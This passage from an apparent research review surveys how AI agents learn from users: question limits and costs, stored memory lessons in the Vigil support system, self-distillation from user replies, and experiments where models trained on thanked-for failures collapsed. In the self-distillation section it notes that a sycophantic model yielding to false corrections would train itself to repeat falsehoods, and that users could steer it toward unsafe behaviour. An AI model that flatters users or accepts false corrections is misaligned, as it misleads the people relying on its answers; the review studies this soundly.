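| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
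| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions, finished sooner and got images closer to the photograph. But each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer, so the drop in questions overstates how much effort people saved. Another model scored how similar the images were to the photograph, and it's hard to tell what difference a person would notice from the gains in that score. Pranav M R and colleagues didn't measure whether people were more satisfied.

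Still, this is the best evidence here that asking skills learned from simulated users carry over to real ones. It also exposed a fault in the simulation, which made users lose patience at random. The researchers suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, so a good question could shorten the conversation.

The task suited the assistant because the photograph was always in view, so people could answer almost any question by looking at it. An employee who has to explain how her team handles foreign invoices has nothing comparable to look at.

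### Fewer questions or better ones

An employer could also simply limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried this with eight language models on customer service and shopping tasks. Instead of only counting questions, they estimated how much of the user's attention each one takes:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)

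A language model scores each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A question has a high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can give it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or with its tools. Suppose the office agent asks, "Should I hold this payment until you've seen it?" If the question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value, the penalty for asking it is 1.2. A confusing question about something the employee said earlier might score 10 and 2, for a penalty of 2.3.

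The researchers checked this measure against the judgements of two annotators, who compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When the annotators found one conversation more tiring, it also scored higher on the measure 75% of the time. The value score accounted for most of this agreement, while question length predicted the annotators' judgements barely better than chance.

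Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per conversation on average. Limits had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

Limiting the agents to one question loses half the extra reward that came from asking, as the last column shows. The reward in the third column falls much less because the agents earned about 70% of their usual reward without asking anything. Whether a limit is worthwhile depends on how much people mind being interrupted. It did reliably reduce the burden of questions, while telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced it by only 16%.

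A limit doesn't determine which questions the agent should drop, so the researchers added a review step. Before asking a question, the agent checks it against a record of what the user has said and what its tools have found, then asks it, replaces it with a better one, or drops it. Under the same limits, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13%, while average reward fell only from 44.7 to 43.9 out of 100. The review removed 20% of the least valuable questions and 5% of the most valuable.

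The agent needed the record to review its questions well. Without it, the agent dropped good and bad questions alike and earned less reward for the same demand on the user's attention. But the record could also be misleading. On shopping tasks, the agent sometimes mistook options on a product page for things the shopper had said they wanted, so it didn't ask about them. Asking too few good questions was a bigger problem on these tasks, because even with no limit the agents learned only 31% of what shoppers wanted.

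Results varied more between models than between methods. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much reward per unit of attention as any other model. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Most of the training experiments above used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so their gains may not carry over to models that already ask this well.

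Zhang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of Dong and colleagues' value-of-information method, which had done well in guessing games and shopping. It did not reduce the demand on users' attention. In a follow-up with three GPT models and a limit on questions, agents using the method asked less valuable questions than agents given only the limit. Estimating the value of a reply is probably harder in a long task with tools than in a game with a fixed list of possibilities.

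All the users in these tests were simulated, and their behaviour could reverse the results. With GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, the review step raised the reward by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they were more forthcoming. Nobody knows which kind of user is more realistic, and an office probably has both.

### Asking for knowledge

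Most of these agents learned to ask people what they wanted. The simulated users knew which year they meant, which image they wanted or which product they would accept, and training rewarded the agent for finding this out. An agent trained this way may become very good at asking clarifying questions without getting better at asking to be taught.

CIGAsk offers some evidence of this. It tested the trained model on two sets of general-knowledge questions. When the model had to answer directly, it scored only 56 out of 100 on one set and 26 on the other, so it clearly lacked many of the answers. When it was allowed to ask, it did so on only 5.6% and 9.4% of the questions, and the paper's examples of its questions were about ambiguous words and time periods. The model had learned to ask what a question meant, but it usually guessed when the question was clear but it lacked the answer.

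That is reasonable behaviour towards someone who doesn't know either. But a user who doesn't know the answer can still help, as another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. The agent had to solve a research problem by searching documents, and the simulated user knew some useful clues but not the solution. With no limit on questions, the agents scored 32.7. With limits of one to eight questions, they averaged 29.6 and demanded only 16% less of the user's attention. This trade-off was worse than in customer service, because each clue could narrow the search.

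The reply reward in CIGAsk could be adapted to requests for teaching. The agent would earn a reward for asking when the reply raises the probability of the right answer, such as when an accounts clerk names the right form. It would lose reward if a colleague confidently named last year's form, because that reply lowers the probability. With enough practice, an agent might learn whom to ask as well as what to ask.

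Developers would need simulated people who differ in what they know, including some who are wrong. They would also need questions with known answers, which are scarce in an office. Like REVOIR, these methods don't count a question's benefit to later tasks. Developers could count it by giving the agent five Norwegian invoices in separate conversations, letting it ask about the first, and rewarding it for getting all five right.

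## Does the agent keep what it is taught?

To get all five invoices right, the agent has to find the clerk's answer again when the second invoice arrives and work out which invoices it covers. Suppose the clerk says that a Norwegian software firm should fill in form B. The agent could lose this answer by the next conversation, or it could wrongly send form B to every foreign supplier. A reply counts as teaching only if it changes what the agent does later and leads it to act correctly in cases the teacher never mentioned.

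### One instruction, step by step

An agent from 1995 met this standard in a very small world. Huffman and Laird, in *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, described Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot in a room with tables, blocks and buttons. Whenever its knowledge ran out, it stopped and asked its instructor what to do, which makes it a working version of Kashyap's proposal 22 years before he made it. This is how it learned from the command "Pick up the red block":

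1. The robot could move around and open and close its hand, but it had no procedure for picking things up, so it asked for one. The instructor told it to move to the yellow table, move its arm above the red block, move down, close the hand and move up. The second step led to another question, because the arm was too low, and the instructor told it to raise the arm first.
2. The robot carried out the steps and memorised them exactly. It couldn't yet work out why any of them mattered, because it didn't know what picking up was supposed to achieve.
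3. When the instructor said that the task was finished, the robot guessed the goal by listing everything that had changed. It was now at a table and holding the block, and the block and hand were in the air. It showed the instructor this list, and the instructor could strike out the part about the table.
4. Now that it had a goal, the robot replayed each step in an internal simulation and recorded which facts the step needed in order to lead to the goal. The table's colour made no difference. It did matter that the block was on that table, that the block was small, and that the hand was open.
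5. It stored a general rule for each step. The first one said, in effect, that to pick up a small object with an open hand, the robot should go to the table the object is on.

After this, the robot could pick up a green block without help. The memorised version would have worked only for the red block and only from the same starting position.

Huffman and Laird give another example of the problem with memorising. An instructor wants the robot to hold an office door open and tells it to pick up a red block and drop it next to the door. A robot that learned by rote would fetch a red block for every door. The useful lesson is to fetch anything it can lift that weighs more than about five pounds, because the weight holds the door open. This rule broadens the instruction by no longer requiring a red block, but also narrows it by requiring a minimum weight.

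The robot could find such a rule only if it already had enough knowledge to explain the instruction. When the researchers deleted its knowledge that closing the hand around a block means holding it, the simulation never reached the goal. The robot then fell back on rules of thumb and learned a procedure for picking up blocks of any size, including those too big for its hand. A language model has a great deal of knowledge about doors and blocks but probably none about why the accounts department uses form B, so with office rules it is in much the same position as the robot with the missing fact.

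Instructo-Soar also learned only when it was stuck. If it did something inefficiently but successfully, it never asked, and the instructor had no way to interrupt it. It could fill gaps in its knowledge but couldn't correct false beliefs.

### Lessons stored as text

Most agents that learn from users today use persistent memory, and they face a choice between memorising what users teach them and generalising from it. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) prompts an agent to take notes whenever a user gives it feedback, and specifies that "the aim is generalization, not focusing on concrete examples".

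In *Help Without Being Asked*, Liu, He and Zhang (2026) describe Vigil, the largest deployment discussed here, which they built for the customer support chats of ByteDance's cloud business. Vigil joins a chat after a human analyst has taken over. If the customer asks something it can answer, it replies. If it can't find a good enough source, it stays silent, and the analyst has to answer as part of the job. Vigil then extracts the analyst's answer from the chat and stores it with the question.

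In June 2025 a host machine failed and the automatic rescue procedure did not start. Vigil could not help the first customer who reported the problem. The engineers' workaround was to move the service to a spare machine by hand. Later that day, Vigil gave this workaround to another customer before an analyst had replied.

A stored answer can be too broad, so Vigil reviews its entries whenever someone doesn't accept a reply based on them. It compares its reply with what the analyst says afterwards. It keeps the entry if the two agree, rewrites it if they differ slightly, and deletes the entries behind the reply if the reply was completely wrong. In July 2025 it had learned to fix a certain upload error by changing how the file name was encoded. The next customer with the same error message rejected this fix, because their problem came from a bug in one version of a programming kit. Vigil needed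 both cases to learn when the first fix didn't apply, and it added that condition to the entry.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 300 conversations, with a language model judging whether Vigil's answers were correct:

| Model behind Vigil | No stored lessons | Lessons without review | Lessons with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 53.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.2% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
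| Seed-1.6 | 15.4% | 40.9% | 59.1% |

ByteDance's own model, Seed-1.6, was the worst of these three without lessons, but with lessons it easily beat GPT-5 without lessons. ByteDance uses Seed-1.6 in practice, so about four in ten of Vigil's answers are wrong. By January 2026, Vigil had stored 272,325 entries from ten months of chats. Some bad entries probably passed review, because Vigil also keeps an entry when nobody mentions the topic again, and a customer may have given up.

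Vigil never asks to be taught, and its instructions forbid it from asking the customer for more information. It can learn without asking because someone else has to answer the question anyway, and that person is usually qualified. An office agent could learn the same way by reading the channel where the clerk answers the employee, if the clerk answers there rather than by phone.

### A verdict or a correction

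How much an agent learns also depends on how much information the feedback contains. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, compared two kinds of feedback on 97 simulated banking tasks. In each task, a customer makes a request and the agent must find the right procedure among roughly 700 policy documents. The agent tried every task four times. The model's weights stayed fixed, but after each attempt the agent could write a rule to memory for what to do in a particular situation.

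With the weaker kind of feedback, the agent learned only whether the attempt had succeeded, which is one bit. With the stronger kind, it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure. The average success rates over the four attempts were:

| Model | No memory | One-bit verdict | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |

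Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. It solved 22 of these at least once with corrections, but only 5 with verdicts. This makes sense, because after a negative verdict the agent knows what to avoid but still has to find the right action among many.

However, the agents did not always retain corrections. After Mistral Large had solved a task with the help of corrections, it solved the same task on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With verdicts alone the rate was 88%, perhaps because the agent had found those solutions itself and they suited it. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 83% of its successes after corrections. When a model loses a third of its successes, it takes more expected invoices to make a question worthwhile.

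The rules were general enough for another model to use. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time when it read the memory that Claude Sonnet 5 had built, which was better than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, to 31.4%, when it read the weaker model's memory.

But there is little sign that a lesson from one task helped with another. When the agent first tried the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts went about as well as they did with no memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect that the tasks have too little in common. The gains therefore came from repeating the same task in a new conversation, as would happen with five similar invoices from Norway, and a first invoice from Denmark would be a harder test.

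The feedback was also always correct, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. They ran each condition only once.

### Taking a lesson back

The right form may change in January, and the agent then has to stop using what it learned. Telling it in the chat may not be enough. *Interview with Minji Park* (Smith, 2026) describes a test by Park, a doctoral student in Korea, and two colleagues. They took 44 conversations in which a user gave a value and later replaced it, and compared removing the old value from the text the model was reading with retracting it in the stored memory. The model did equally well at first, but on the next turn the old value came back in 31 of the 44 conversations after removal and in none after retraction.

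Users rarely think about what an agent has stored. They correct the answer in front of them, for example by saying "no, that's the old form." *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that looks for such remarks and responds by adding, updating or deleting an entry in its stored text, or by leaving the text unchanged.

### Lessons trained into the weights

Stored text is useful only if the agent retrieves and follows it. Developers can avoid both steps by training the lesson into the model, but then they need a way to turn an ordinary conversation into a training signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) does this through self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own hindsight.

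In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model writes, "YES, water is wet." The user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. The model then goes through its original answer again with the complaint added to the prompt, and the method compares the two probabilities it gives to each token:

signal = log P(token, given the conversation and the complaint) − log P(token, given the conversation)

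Suppose the comma after YES originally had a probability of 60%, but only 3% once the model has seen the complaint. The signal is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes the comma less likely the next time someone asks such a question. The signal for the word YES is near zero or positive. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two sets of probabilities would have been nearly the same, and training would hardly have changed the model.

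The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 conversations between people and older chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. A version with 4 billion weights improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, though it got slightly worse at hard maths and coding problems. When the researchers trained the smaller version to imitate the chatbots' replies in the same conversations, its win rate fell to 18.9%, so the useful information was in what the users wrote back.

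The method also learned personal preferences quickly. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the smaller model's replies beat those of its untrained version more than 85% of the time. When the user switched to the opposite preference, the model adapted to it.

The method is less suited to teaching facts. Suppose the agent names form A and the employee replies, "No, it's form B." The tested version scores only the tokens the model wrote, so it makes "A" less likely but does not single out "B" as the replacement. The signal also depends on the model's reaction to the user's message, so a sycophantic model that gives in to a false correction would train itself to repeat the falsehood. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish a well-meaning user from one steering the model toward unsafe behaviour.

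### How far should a lesson reach?

Another problem with training on a user's whole message is that some parts may apply more widely than others. An employee might write, "That's last year's form. Could you put the deadline in bold? And is the canteen open on Friday?" The first remark should change every later answer about the form. The second may apply only to this employee or this kind of answer, and the third teaches nothing about the original question.

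Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort the parts of a message with a simple test. They consider all the replies that would fully satisfy the original request:

- If every such reply has the property the user asks for, the remark is a "Fix". Any good answer would name the current form.
- If only some of them have it, the remark is a "Spec". An answer can be perfectly good without bold type.
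- If the remark is unclear, contradicts the request or is about something else, it is a "Null", and the model doesn't learn from it.

The SLIFT system then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The first adapter learns the Fixes through self-distillation, so they become the model's default behaviour. The second learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the first adapter's reply, then either leaves the reply unchanged or specifies what to change.

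Li and colleagues tested this on MemoryBench, where a model first learns from simulated feedback and then answers requests it has not seen before. The average scores were:

| | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 14B |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Best of four memory systems | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| Self-distillation on whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Self-distillation on whole messages barely improved one model and made the other worse, while sorting the lessons first brought a clear improvement. Ministral's score fell from 53.2 to 51.1 when Fixes and Specs went through the same adapter. Learning when to leave a reply alone mattered even more on a test of following exact instructions, where training without examples of replies that needed no change reduced the share of prompts Ministral handled correctly from 69.7% to 57.6%.

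All four memory systems in MemoryBench did worse than no learning. This need not conflict with the banking experiment, because the agents there met the same tasks again, whereas the requests in MemoryBench were new. Text about old cases may distract a model when the new case is different. That is a reason for the office agent to store a rule with its conditions and look it up only when a new invoice meets them.

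SLIFT's gains were smaller when it learned from real conversations than from simulated ones. Li and colleagues had a language model check whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on. It passed 97.0% of the simulated feedback and 50.4% of the real feedback. Most experiments on learning from users rely on simulated users, so the feedback in them is probably better than real users would give.

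### When users are polite about failure

A user's reaction can be clear and still be misleading. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased their users. He ran 127 of these "lives", each lasting 14 days to a year, with Qwen models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, a simulated user reacted to each attempt, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Overnight training then made the model more likely to repeat the attempts the judge had accepted, including any failures among them.

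Most of the lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Kongsilp compared several judges. After 14 days, the average scores on test tasks, out of 100, were:

| What decided which attempts to learn from | Score |
|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model's own judgement | 27 |
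| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23 |
| No training | 14 |

The models that judged themselves did well at first, averaging 55 and 45 after a week, but then declined. Five models that judged themselves with the help of the user's words averaged 5 after a full year. A model trained on true outcomes for a year still scored 61.

Kongsilp then built a separate program to read the users' reactions. It never saw the model's work, and the model couldn't change it. The first version worked well with users who said plainly whether the purchase was right. For the second version, he made the users behave more like people, so some of them thanked the model and left without what they wanted. One asked for a pair of loafers, which the model never bought, and wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The program gave this its top score. Three of the five lives with this version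 collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 after the first night, when the model had trained on no more than three such failures, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57.

The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. This test is not fully independent, since Kongsilp wrote the new labelling guide after seeing the collapse and included a nearly identical example. Four of the five new lives scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to those trained on true outcomes, but the fifth collapsed after a single bad lesson on its first night.

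The four good lives then declined too, to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90% of their lessons were real successes. Clear approval was rare, so they had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the models trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline, since some earlier lives with even fewer lessons held steady for two weeks.

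Across 97 of the 14-day lives, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share always went with a lower score). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night gives better evidence, since all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that relied on the reaction reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had learned nothing at all.

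These collapses are large partly because the skill was simple. Before training, the models usually ran out of steps without buying anything, and most of what they learned was to press the button that completes a purchase. The products they chose did not fit the requests any better. A few bad lessons were enough to make a model go back to not buying, but they might do less damage to a larger model or a subtler skill.

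### Thanks from someone who cannot see the result

In WebShop the user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, where an agent changes bookings and orders for simulated customers who can't see the company's database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights. The agent failed, but the customer thanked it and said this was all they had needed.

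The reaction reader was right that the customer was sincerely satisfied, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures that customers had thanked the agent for. Over 30 days, the share of test tasks the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%. Reading the customers' words more accurately could not have prevented this, because the customers didn't know that anything was wrong.

Training on true outcomes didn't fully solve the problem either. The larger model's success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three-quarters of its successes came from airline tasks, so it trained mostly on those. It got better at them and much worse at phone support, which it never practised.

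Kongsilp concludes that a user's verdict is worth learning from only when the user could check the result. In the office, the employee who asked for the form can't check it, so her thanks shouldn't count as confirmation. The accounts clerk can check it, and so can the bank when the payment goes through. The agent could mark the answer as unconfirmed until one of them has checked it. It could also rely on an employee's reaction to things she can see, such as whether a report has the columns she wanted.

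All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Kongsilp wrote the ones in WebShop himself. An office agent that stores its lessons as text is also safer, because someone can delete a bad entry.

### Do requested answers teach better?

Kashyap's proposal assumes that an agent learns well by asking. The agent could instead wait for corrections or watch how people react. No experiment discussed here teaches the same language model the same lessons in each of these ways and then compares how it handles new cases. In a fair test, people would also have to spend the same amount of time teaching with each method.

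Some studies come close. In the film experiment by Li, Miller and colleagues, a program that could ask questions did far better than one that couldn't, but the one that couldn't ask got no answers. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), a survey, mentions a 2010 experiment by Cakmak and colleagues that compared a robot with and without the option of asking its teacher. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) reports that a robot learned better from 500 simulated people when it chose informative questions than when it asked at random. Both versions of that robot asked questions, so the result supports choosing informative questions over random ones but doesn't cover corrections.

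The most relevant evidence comes from *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), which studied a chatbot that asked users for feedback when they seemed dissatisfied with its replies. Recent feedback was more useful for training than old feedback, probably because it was about mistakes the current chatbot was making. Recent examples of ordinary conversation were no more useful than old ones. The study also compared asking when the user seemed dissatisfied with asking when the chatbot was uncertain. Dissatisfaction is a promising trigger because it can reveal mistakes that an agent made confidently, as long as the user can tell that something is wrong.

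Unrequested feedback is plentiful. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, found explicit feedback in about 30% of the chats they checked. They extracted hundreds of thousands of examples from over a million conversations, and training on these improved their models. Asking for more feedback could lead users to give less. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022) compared several kinds of feedback from paid crowd workers, but warns that ordinary users might stop using a system that kept requesting detailed comments.

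In the banking experiment, Mistral Large learned much more from corrections than from verdicts, which suggests that the content of a reply matters a great deal. The agent had not asked for either kind of reply. If the employee volunteers the name of the right form, the agent may learn as much as if it had asked her.

Asking lets the agent find out which other cases a lesson applies to, which is hard to learn any other way. In one of Huffman and Laird's dialogues, the instructor tells Instructo-Soar never to grasp red blocks. Instructo-Soar asks why not, and the instructor explains that red blocks are explosive. An office agent that hears only "No, it's form B" has to guess whether the form applies to Norway, to software or only to this supplier, unless it asks the clerk, who is still looking at the invoice.
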